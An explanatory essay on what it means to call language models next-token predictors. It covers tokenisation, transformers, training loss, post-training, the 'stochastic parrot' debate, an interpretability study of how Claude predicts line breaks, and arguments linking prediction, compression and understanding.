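# Are language and video models mainly next-token predictors, and how much does that explain?

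## What does it mean for a model to predict the next token?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. Engineers call this calculation next-token prediction. They use the same name for the first and largest stage of training, in which a model gets better at the task by predicting tokens across a huge body of text. Outside engineering, people also use the phrase to describe what these systems are, often with "just" in front of it. They may be making a claim about the model's output, its training, or what goes on inside it.

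### Tokens, attention and a list of probabilities

Neural networks work on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number on the list. Tokens can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. Common words usually get a token to themselves and rare ones split into several. One widespread way to build the list, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and keeps merging whichever neighbouring pair occurs most often in a sample of text. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, used 40,000 such merges. Vocabularies have grown since. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin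 Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives 250,624 tokens for the five larger models and 64,256 for the smallest. (A smaller vocabulary saves memory, but it cuts the same text into more pieces.)

The network that processes these tokens is nearly always a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The first GPT had 12 layers, and the largest K2-Horizon model has 61.

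Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which lets a position draw on other positions. From every position's vector the layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer compares that position's query with the keys of the positions available to it, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In symbols,

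$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold all the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers with a sum of 1. In "The keys to the old cabinet", for example, the position of "cabinet" can draw directly on "keys", four words back, and it is "keys" that makes "are" a better continuation than "is". The second part of the layer is a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

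GPT-style models add a mask that sets the attention weight of every later position to zero, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it was supposed to predict.

The numbers a network computes in its layers are called activations, and researchers study them to learn what the model is doing internally. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A single run of the largest K2-Horizon model therefore produces 250,624 probabilities rather than a word.

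A separate and much simpler piece of software picks the next token. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. Suppose these three have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, "right". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "around" three times in ten on average. A setting called temperature ($T$) controls how much sampling favors the likelier tokens. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T=0.5$ the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperatures above 1 they move closer together.

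The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. This loop is called autoregressive generation. Because each token is chosen with some randomness, the same question can get different answers, and one answer is weak evidence about what a model has learned. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a product draws from it, and attributes much of the blandness of chatbot prose to product choices such as a low temperature.

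### How training scores a prediction

Training compares the same list of probabilities with real text. The blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* uses the example "The cat sat on the mat". If every word is one token, the model has five predictions to make: "cat" given "The", "sat" given "The cat", and so on to "mat". The mask lets a transformer make all five in a single pass. Because the text itself supplies the right answers, nobody has to label anything, which makes it practical to train on trillions of tokens.

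The score is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a model $q$,

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and the training objective, in the definition that Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use, is the average of this quantity over the texts in the training distribution. Lower is better. Here is the calculation for the cat, with "The" as given, invented probabilities, and logarithms to base 2, so that the loss comes out in bits.

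| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 1/16 | 4 |
| The cat | sat | 1/4 | 2 |
| The cat sat | on | 1/2 | 1 |
| The cat sat on | the | 1/2 | 1 |
| The cat sat on the | mat | 1/4 | 2 |

The total is 10 bits over five predictions, an average of 2.

In the last row, the model gave "mat" a probability of 1/4. It may well have given "floor" 1/2, in which case its best guess was wrong, but the loss was only 2 bits. If it had instead put 99% on "floor" and 1/1024 on "mat", the loss for that one prediction would have been 10 bits, as much as for the whole sentence before, and the average would have risen from 2 to 3.6. A probability of zero would have made the loss infinite. Complete certainty about "mat" would have reduced the loss by only 2 bits, so overconfidence increases the loss on average. The expected loss is lowest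 when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If "mat" follows in a quarter of such cases, the best probability to give it is 1/4.

Researchers often convert the loss $L$ into perplexity, which *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) defines as $2^L$. A loss of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The overconfident version of the model has a perplexity of about 12. The first GPT reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its collection of books.

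The five probabilities in the table multiply to 1/1024, the probability the model gives to the rest of the sentence after "The". Multiplying next-token probabilities works the same way for texts of any length. Cao and Vempala point out that, ignoring the amount of computation required, making the next token as likely as possible at every step is the same objective as making whole documents as likely as possible. Training is therefore less short-sighted than the word "next" can make it sound.

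After computing the loss, the training algorithm very slightly changes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, of which large models have billions) in the direction that would have given the right tokens more probability. It then repeats the process with more text.

During training, a model predicts each token from the real text before it, even where its own earlier predictions were wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. During generation, the model instead receives its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) urges researchers to distinguish the two, because critics tend to blame "next-token prediction" for a failure without specifying whether the problem is in how the model learned or how it writes.

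### From base model to chat assistant

Pretraining, the stage described so far, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant through further stages, together called post-training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied an early three-step recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs to make those with higher rewards more likely. The reward model supplied the rewards. Recipes in 2026 have more stages. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion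 tokens, then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen ones, a stage it calls mid-training. It then made five copies of the model and used reinforcement learning to specialise each in one area, such as search or scientific reasoning. A verifier scored the outcome of each attempt. The team merged the five sets of parameters into one model and finished with another round of imitation, using demonstrations that targeted the remaining gaps.

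### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT

Treating language as a prediction problem predates the transformer by more than sixty years. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced imitation English from frequency tables. In his most elaborate version, he did autoregressive generation by hand with a context of one word, choosing each word according to how often it follows the word before it. The result held together for a few words at a time.

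Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon used a person instead of the tables. He reasoned that anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows a great deal about its statistics, and that a guessing game can measure this knowledge. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space, and learned the right answer after each guess. In one typical run, the subject got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69%. The errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the character was right. The first guess was right for 79 of 102 characters, and only eight characters took more than five guesses.

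Guesses were more accurate with more context. With no preceding text, the best first guess is a space, which is right about 18% of the time. A subject who knew the preceding 100 letters was right on the first guess in 80 cases out of 100. From results like these, Shannon estimated the entropy of literary English, the uncertainty that remains about the next letter for an ideal predictor, at around one bit per letter. It would be 4.76 bits if all 27 characters were equally likely. No model's average cross-entropy loss can be lower than the entropy, because some of what people write can't be predicted from what they have written so far.

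GPT-style models play this game with tokens in place of letters and a transformer in place of the subject. Radford and colleagues pretrained one on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it with labelled examples for each of 12 language tasks, such as answering exam questions about a passage. It beat the best earlier results on nine of them. Two years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Instead of fine-tuning it, the researchers put a description of the task and a few examples into the prompt, and the model continued the text.

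Shlegeris and colleagues asked 60 people to guess the next token of ordinary web text. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. (Shannon's subject scored 69%, but he was guessing letters, which are much easier to guess than tokens, since a token is usually several letters long.) Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and the seven people who made over 500 guesses each did no better than the rest. Some of the gap may come from the odd way software splits text into tokens, since the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that are whole words. Still, people who write far better than GPT-3 did are worse at this task, so predicting tokens and writing well are different skills.

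### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a chatbot a next-token predictor may mean only that it outputs one token at a time. This is true of most chat models. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* puts nearly all well-known language models in this group, including GPT, Claude and Qwen; the exceptions are diffusion models, which refine many positions in parallel. But this describes only the form of the output. It explains little about how a model produces that output, just as knowing that a person types one character at a time explains little about how they think.

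The phrase can also mean that developers trained the model to predict tokens. This is true of pretraining, and of mid-training if there is any. Training the model to imitate written answers still compares each prediction with the correct next token. Reinforcement learning instead scores a response as a whole, as *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* stresses. A finished chat model still outputs a probability for every token, but those probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what comes next in a body of human text.

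The strongest reading is that the model's internal computation consists only of word statistics, meaning records of how often words follow or accompany one another. Shannon's 1948 generator worked that way. A transformer's one-token output and training loss don't show whether it does too, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, and any procedure that produces the same probabilities gets the same loss. The blog post's example is "Nine plus nine makes". A program that has counted how often each word follows this phrase will favour "eighteen", and so will a program that can add. To tell them apart, a researcher has to try sums that weren't in the training text or look at the activations.

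A language model cannot rely only on looking up sequences from its training text. A vocabulary of 250,624 tokens allows about $10^{54}$ different sequences of ten tokens, and 15.1 trillion tokens of training text can contain only about $10^{13}$ of them. Even if only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences make sense, most long prompts are new to the model, so it needs some way of applying what it learned from other texts. This conclusion is limited, because statistics about short phrases and similar words could account for part of that ability. Lin accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate description of the mechanism but not as a complete account of the systems that companies build around it. What a model computes to produce its next-token probabilities is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by model and task.

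## What do people infer from calling a model "just" a next-token predictor?

Developers do pretrain these models to predict tokens, but that doesn't establish that the models can't understand what they write. Many people think it does, and that they can therefore settle the question without looking inside a model. Their argument is popular partly because its premise is true, at least of pretraining.

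### The dismissive case and its missing premise

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Much of the paper is about dangers such as biased and undocumented training data, and Lin complains that later users detached the phrase from that wider critique. The paper argues that a language pairs forms (the marks on the page) with meanings, and that a model trained on text has no access to the meanings because the text contains only the forms. It adds that people who communicate intend to convey something and keep track of what their listener knows. A language model has never shared a thought with a listener, the paper argues, so any intent that readers find in its text comes from the readers. On this view, the model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine.

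This argument rests on the premise that text alone doesn't supply meaning, so it doesn't depend on a model predicting the *next* token. The discussion of understanding deals largely with BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in hidden words anywhere in a passage, and the argument applies to it just as well.

Tyler Austin Harper gave a popular version in The Atlantic's *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works* (June 2025). He called language models "impressive probability gadgets" that write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to follow another. They "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, he wrote. "Cannot" is a much stronger word than "do not", and the argument needs three steps to reach it:

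1. Training rewarded the model only for predicting tokens.
2. Nothing that such training can produce amounts to understanding.
3. So the model can't understand anything.

The argument depends on step 2, which usually goes unstated. Bender and colleagues support it by arguing that meaning is missing from the data. Describing a model as a guesser of words doesn't support it, because training adjusts whatever internal process produces the probabilities. If some form of understanding improved those probabilities, training would favor it.

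Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the jump from step 1 to step 3 the redescription fallacy. They argue that people who make it ignore the later training that optimises chatbots for other things, and treat a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

A more modest argument from training succeeds. Suppose someone's only evidence that a chatbot understands grief is that it writes movingly about grief. The model was trained on a vast amount of human writing on the subject, and skilled imitation might read the same way, so the evidence is weaker than it seemed. That doesn't show that the chatbot lacks understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Deflating Deflationism* that arguments from a model's causal history don't decisively refute the opposing view, often because they assume what they are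 meant to prove.

Some of the best-known quotations in this debate were not meant dismissively. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) presents the philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan as an explicit source of the "just" view, because he had written that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction". Later that year, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan rejected that reading. He explained that he wished he had written "cast as" instead of "reduced to", and that he hadn't meant to rule out calling the models intelligent.

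### Technically true, or just misleading?

Kelsey Piper answered Harper in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She calls the next-word description "highbrow misinformation", a term she takes from Joseph Heath. He used it for claims about climate change that are rarely false as worded but leave educated readers with a false belief. Piper mainly argues that predicting text is only the first stage of building a chatbot.

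To demonstrate this, she installed the base version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on her laptop. She typed "who was the president in 1880", and it continued the sentence with an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated those words as more text to continue and wrote about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. Claude, given the same request, wrote a fairly bad poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880.

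The demonstration shows what a raw text predictor can be like. It can't show how much of the difference between GPT-2 and current models comes from later training, because GPT-2 is also far smaller and learned from far less text. Piper admits that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor. A fair test would compare a modern assistant with the base model it came from. GPT-3 could already do many tasks as a base model, which is evidence against Piper's stronger claim that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages.

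Piper also points out that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, which seems odd for a machine that supplies the likeliest continuation. This refutes the idea that models can only produce common phrases, but they could still be predicting text, because a surprising sentence is the likely continuation of a request for one. Piper also says that the two tasks are closely related.

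One of her readers commented that Harper was right. The commenter wrote that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that fine-tuning and hidden prompts shift the distribution of predictions, but the base model already holds almost all the information. Calling the models next-token predictors correctly describes their output, even after reinforcement learning.

But the commenter's point gives Harper's conclusion little support. If nearly everything a chatbot knows comes from the base model, then next-token training produced that knowledge, and the more impressive the chatbot seems, the less plausible step 2 becomes. Piper's other evidence, that Claude fixed a crash in a video game after finding and reading a screenshot of the error message, carries the same weight here whichever stage of training made it possible.

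### Confusing a system with what shaped it

Scott Alexander leaves later training aside. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), he argues that calling a model "just" a next-token predictor confuses levels of optimisation by mistaking the process that shaped the system for what the system does. He compares people and language models at each level.

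| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | Companies seeking profit |
| How it learns | Predicting what the senses will deliver next | Predicting the next token |
| What it has learned | Facts about tigers, the steps of a sum | Facts and procedures that help to predict text |
| How it carries this out | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns in activations |

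He writes that people are as much predictors as language models are if we judge both by how they learn, but that neither is a predictor if we judge them by what they have learned to do.

Alexander gives evolution as an example. It shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone working through a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to choose celibacy. He concedes that the comparison is "slightly off", because in his scheme the AI company corresponds to evolution, and next-token prediction is one level further in.

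The example refutes step 2 as a general principle, because it shows that a process can select for one thing and still produce something that thinks about others. It doesn't show that language models think. Evolution applied the same criterion to bacteria as to brains, so we can infer very little about what it produced from the criterion alone. The two cases also differ, because working through a sum isn't an act of reproduction, whereas a base model does output a next-token prediction every time it runs. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes the model's output as well as its training.

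Alexander thinks the closer parallel is predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. On this account, a child learns to add partly because being able to add helps the child predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He admits this is oversimplified.

Neuroscientists have found evidence that the brain registers violated expectations. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* describes neurons that respond when an expected sound fails to arrive, which is hard to explain as a reaction to the sound. The evidence about words is less certain. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues recorded brain activity in people listening to a story. The activity just before a word contained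 information about the word the listeners expected, even when a different one followed.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found the same apparent signs of next-word prediction in two systems that can't predict anything, one representing only the current word and the other only the current sound. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, as in "Statue of Liberty", so a record of the current word also contains information about the next. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, concludes that the original method can't provide compelling evidence of predictive computation in the brain. The brain may still predict words, but these recordings don't show whether it does.

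Brette (2026), in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, raises a more basic objection. The founding model of predictive coding, from 1999, processed still images, and its "prediction" was an estimate of the current image, not a future one. Researchers have since built versions that handle sequences, but Brette considers these rather different models. He also doubts that forecasts of raw sensation explain much anticipation. Someone who sees clouds expects to get wet *unless* they take an umbrella, which is not a prediction of the next pattern on their retina. Language models also differ from people in that their parameters stay fixed once training ends, as Newport emphasises in *When it Comes to AI*, whereas people keep learning.

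So the claim that people are next-sensation predictors is a contested hypothesis, but Alexander's argument that step 2 is a bad principle doesn't depend on it. He also claims that the insides of a language model look like ordinary thinking. That claim needs evidence, and he turns to an experiment to support it.

### How Claude decides where to break a line

The experiment comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper studies how a model predicts line breaks, which is next-token prediction in the most literal sense because a line break is a token. Many emails, court rulings and source code files have lines of a fixed maximum width. Predicting where such a line breaks requires the number of characters already in it, the maximum it can hold, and the length of the next word. A person can see all this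 on the page, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't include character counts.

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model predicts a line break.

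The team traced the calculation through three stages:

1. Several attention heads (parts of a layer that each run their own attention calculation) combine the lengths of the tokens since the last break into an estimate of the character count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A straight line would leave neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful.
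2. Other heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve. Their query and key calculations rotate one curve against the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The attention score is then high when the line is nearly full. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit, and together they give a good estimate of the number of characters left.
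3. The model represents the characters left and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. This makes the decision geometrically simple, because a flat boundary separates most of the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

A pattern in the activations might have no influence on the output, so the researchers tested this one by altering it. Erasing the six-dimensional count seriously worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the count with the average activations for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

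The researchers also disrupted the prediction by inserting the characters "@@" into the "aluminum" text, where they meant nothing. In a common format for listing changes to code, "@@" marks positions, and some of the counting heads attend to it. In the altered text, those heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect mostly looked like pieces of code.

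This account is detailed, but it covers only one behaviour in one model. The team didn't establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles words that span several tokens. Other models may not handle line breaks equally well. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested open models and found that size alone doesn't determine their skill at this task.

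Still, the study is clear evidence against the strongest version of "just". A table of which tokens tend to follow which couldn't place the line breaks, because the same words need a break at one line width and not at another. The model calculates quantities that appear nowhere in its input, and it has to estimate the next word before it can determine whether that word fits. This is a much shorter look ahead than the planning researchers have found when models write rhymes. However, internal calculation is compatible with understanding but not sufficient for it, since a word processor also counts characters and wraps lines, and nobody thinks it understands the text.

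### What would count as understanding?

Part of the remaining disagreement is philosophical. Millière and Buckner begin with whether a model's words mean anything. Sceptics such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that text alone can't connect words to the world, much as nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary, which defines words only by other words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply with the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because their use of the name traces back through other speakers to the person who first received it. A model's words might inherit their reference in the same way. The standard objection is that, for Kripke, each speaker must intend to use the name as others did, and it's unclear whether a model can intend anything.

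Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Text is full of evidence about how concepts relate. Critics answer that statistical correlations may only mimic the inferences that give a concept its role. They add that an influential version of the theory also requires links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks.

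Another debate is about whether models have internal representations, which can partly be tested. Millière and Buckner set out an account on which a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Claude's character count seems to meet both conditions. A probe, a simple predictor that reads information from activations, recovered the count very accurately, and the interventions showed that the model uses it. Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be *wrong*, which requires some fact about what it is supposed to track. That fact might come from the system's history of selection, which for a language model means its training.

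The training objective matters on this theory of representation. Next-token prediction selects for internal states that track text, and it isn't obvious that it can give any of them the function of tracking the world outside text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can, because human raters reward factually accurate answers. A critic who accepts this theory has a serious reason to care about how developers trained a model, and a better one than the slogan provides. The theory also makes the later stages of training more important.

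Philosophers also disagree about what reasoning requires. Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, which seems to require beliefs. Less demanding accounts require only procedures that work the same way whatever the subject, as the rules of logic do. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that people may reasonably attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots in a sense that requires no inner experience, but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness. Lin similarly distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. He credits current models with a good deal of functional understanding but none of the experiential kind.

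Whether meaning requires contact with the world and whether understanding requires consciousness are disputes about what the words should mean. No experiment on a model will settle them, and two people could agree on every detail of the line-break study and still disagree. Whether a model applies a general procedure or recalls similar examples, and whether it still succeeds when the wording changes, are questions of fact, though the answers can be mixed. Millière and Buckner cite work on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit that worked regardless of subject matter, but the model's knowledge of the world could override the circuit when logic and plausibility conflicted.

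Harper's sentence contains both kinds of claim. Whether a model writes "by thinking" depends heavily on what he means by thinking. The claim that a model makes statistically informed guesses about the next word is factual, and it is true of a base model's output. But in the one case that Gurnee and colleagues worked through in detail, this description leaves out nearly everything the model does to arrive at the guess.

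## What must a model learn to predict text well?

In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text. His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot, a large cast and a trail of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone in a room and begins to name the criminal. Predicting that name well seems to require having worked out who did it. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network learns about the world by learning to predict the projection.

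*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example. A student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering, so the transcript contains only the question and the answer. To predict the answer, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows and how the professor will apply that knowledge. The page concludes that a model that can predict an answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

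Both arguments are about extremely good predictions, and they weaken quickly as predictions get worse. A model trained on a lot of detective fiction could favor the least suspicious character without following the clues. Getting the culprit's name wrong would also barely worsen its overall score. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has five equally likely suspects. Knowing the culprit saves $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits on one token, or about 0.00002 bits per token over the whole book. Following the plot also helps a little with many other tokens, so the real incentive is larger. A better predictor also doesn't always understand more. The people in Shlegeris and colleagues' guessing game presumably understood web text better than a model with 125 million parameters, yet the model scored higher than all but one of them.

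Sutskever had some early evidence. Before the first GPT, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron in it that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A reviewer's opinion affects which words come next, so tracking it helps the network predict them. An opinion about a product is much simpler than a murder plot, and researchers have since tested whether networks learn the state of more complicated things, such as board games.

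### Why a next-token probability depends on later words

Multiplying next-token probabilities, as with the cat on the mat, is an application of the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The chain rule of probability holds for every distribution over texts. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, a hypothetical optimist uses it to answer critics, arguing that for any process that produces text, some set of next-token probabilities reproduces its distribution exactly.

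The conversion also works in the other direction. To find the probability of a token $y$ after a text $s$, add up the probabilities of all documents that begin with $s$ followed by $y$, then divide by the total for all documents that begin with $s$. Cao and Vempala write this as

$$p(y\mid s)=\frac{\sum_{t}p(s\,y\,t)}{\sum_{t'}p(s\,t')}$$

where $t$ and $t'$ run over every possible ending. The correct probability for the very next token therefore depends on everything that could come after it.

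Suppose the text "My sister works as" is followed by an article and then "accountant" with probability 0.5, "baker" with 0.3 or "engineer" with 0.2. "Accountant" and "engineer" take "an", so the correct probability for "an" is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the probability for "a" is 0.3. Once "an" has appeared, the probability of "accountant" is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the original 0.5.

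A model that ignores which noun is likely to follow might give "an" a probability of only 0.15, because "a" is more common overall. Its average loss on the article would be about 2 bits, compared with 0.88 for the ideal predictor. Training therefore favors using clues about the noun one token before it appears. But a network could give "an" a probability of 0.7 without representing any noun, for instance by learning that "an" is common after "works as" in texts about offices. Researchers have run experiments on the choice between "a" and "an" to find out what models do.

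Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) extend this reasoning to whole responses in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. An ideal predictor would consider every possible response before setting the probabilities for its first token. But they point out that most studies of real models have found only short-range planning.

### Prediction as compression

A good predictor can also compress files without losing any information. Arithmetic coding does this by turning a text into a number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that appears in the text, divides that share the same way among the possible second tokens, and repeats this until the text ends. It then writes only enough binary digits to specify a range inside the last interval.

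In the example, "an" gets the interval from 0 to 0.7 and "a" gets the rest. "Accountant" and "engineer" then divide the first interval between them.

| Text | Probability | Interval | Binary code | Bits used | Ideal length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an accountant | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a baker | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 | 11 | 2 | 1.74 |
| an engineer | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 3 | 2.32 |

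The digit 0 stands for the interval from 0 to 0.5, which is exactly the accountant's. The digits 11 stand for the interval from 0.75 to 1, which lies inside the baker's. Anyone with the same model can compute the same intervals and recover the text from the digits.

The ideal length of the compressed text is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, which by the chain rule equals the sum of the losses on its tokens. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), the actual code is less than two bits longer in total, however long the text is. The sentence about the cat, with its total loss of 10 bits, would take 11. Minimising the training loss is therefore the same as minimising the size of the compressed text. This idea is older than large language models. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) recounts that Schmidhuber and Heil trained a small neural network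 to predict characters in 1996 and used its probabilities to compress text.

Sutskever told Huang that compression was one of OpenAI's two big initial ideas. To compress data really well, he argued, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". Compression does depend on finding regularities. Nobody can compress random digits, but text is compressible because grammar, facts and a reviewer's opinion all make some continuations more likely than others. But gzip, an everyday compression program, saves space mainly by finding repeated strings, and it learns nothing about what the text describes. Prediction and compression are also exactly equivalent, so saying that a model compresses well adds nothing to saying that it has a low loss.

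Compression is a more informative measure if it includes the model's own size. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) adds the length of the model's description to the length of the encoded data. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, compresses far better than gzip if its own size is ignored. But at two bytes per parameter it takes up 140 gigabytes, so it would save space overall only on a much larger collection of text. A model that had stored its training text would save nothing by this measure, because its parameters would contain the text. To make the total small, a model has to use regularities that apply across many texts, though this doesn't determine which regularities a network finds. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* notes that the known results linking prediction and compression concern idealised predictors and don't yet give guarantees for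 actual large language models.

### A theorem about next-token training

Cao and Vempala prove a more specific result about what low loss requires. They replace the notion of understanding with a test that a machine can run. The test uses a program called a distinguisher, which reads the text so far and the next $k$ tokens, then outputs 1 or 0. One distinguisher might output 1 whenever a sum is wrong, and another whenever a bracket never closes. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on real documents and how often it does so on the same openings continued by the model. A model that produced each word from only the previous two would easily fail such tests, because many of its four-word sequences would be ungrammatical.

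Write $p$ for the training distribution, $q$ for the model and $a(d,p,q)$ for the advantage of a checker $d$. For any window length $k$, tolerance $\epsilon$ and size limit $\ell$, Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss can produce a model for which

$$|a(d,p,q)|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every checker } d \text{ of size at most } \ell.$$

The model needs on the order of $k^2(\ell+k)/\epsilon^4$ nodes, however long the documents are. The checkers also have a limited running time, $\tau$. The method picks a size at random from a suitable range, then trains a model of that size and a slightly larger one, each to the lowest possible loss. If the larger model's loss is hardly lower, the method keeps the smaller model. With probability at least 0.9, those two sizes are enough.

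The proof starts from boosting, a method for improving a model by correcting its detectable mistakes. Suppose a checker flags 30% of the model's continuations but only 10% of real ones, an advantage of $\alpha=0.2$. Multiplying the probability of every flagged continuation by $e^{-0.2}$, about 0.82, and rescaling so the total is 1 again lowers the model's flagged share to 26%. Cao and Vempala prove that a correction of this kind, applied to blocks of $k$ tokens, lowers the average next-token loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. So correcting a mistake that only shows up over many tokens also improves next-token prediction.

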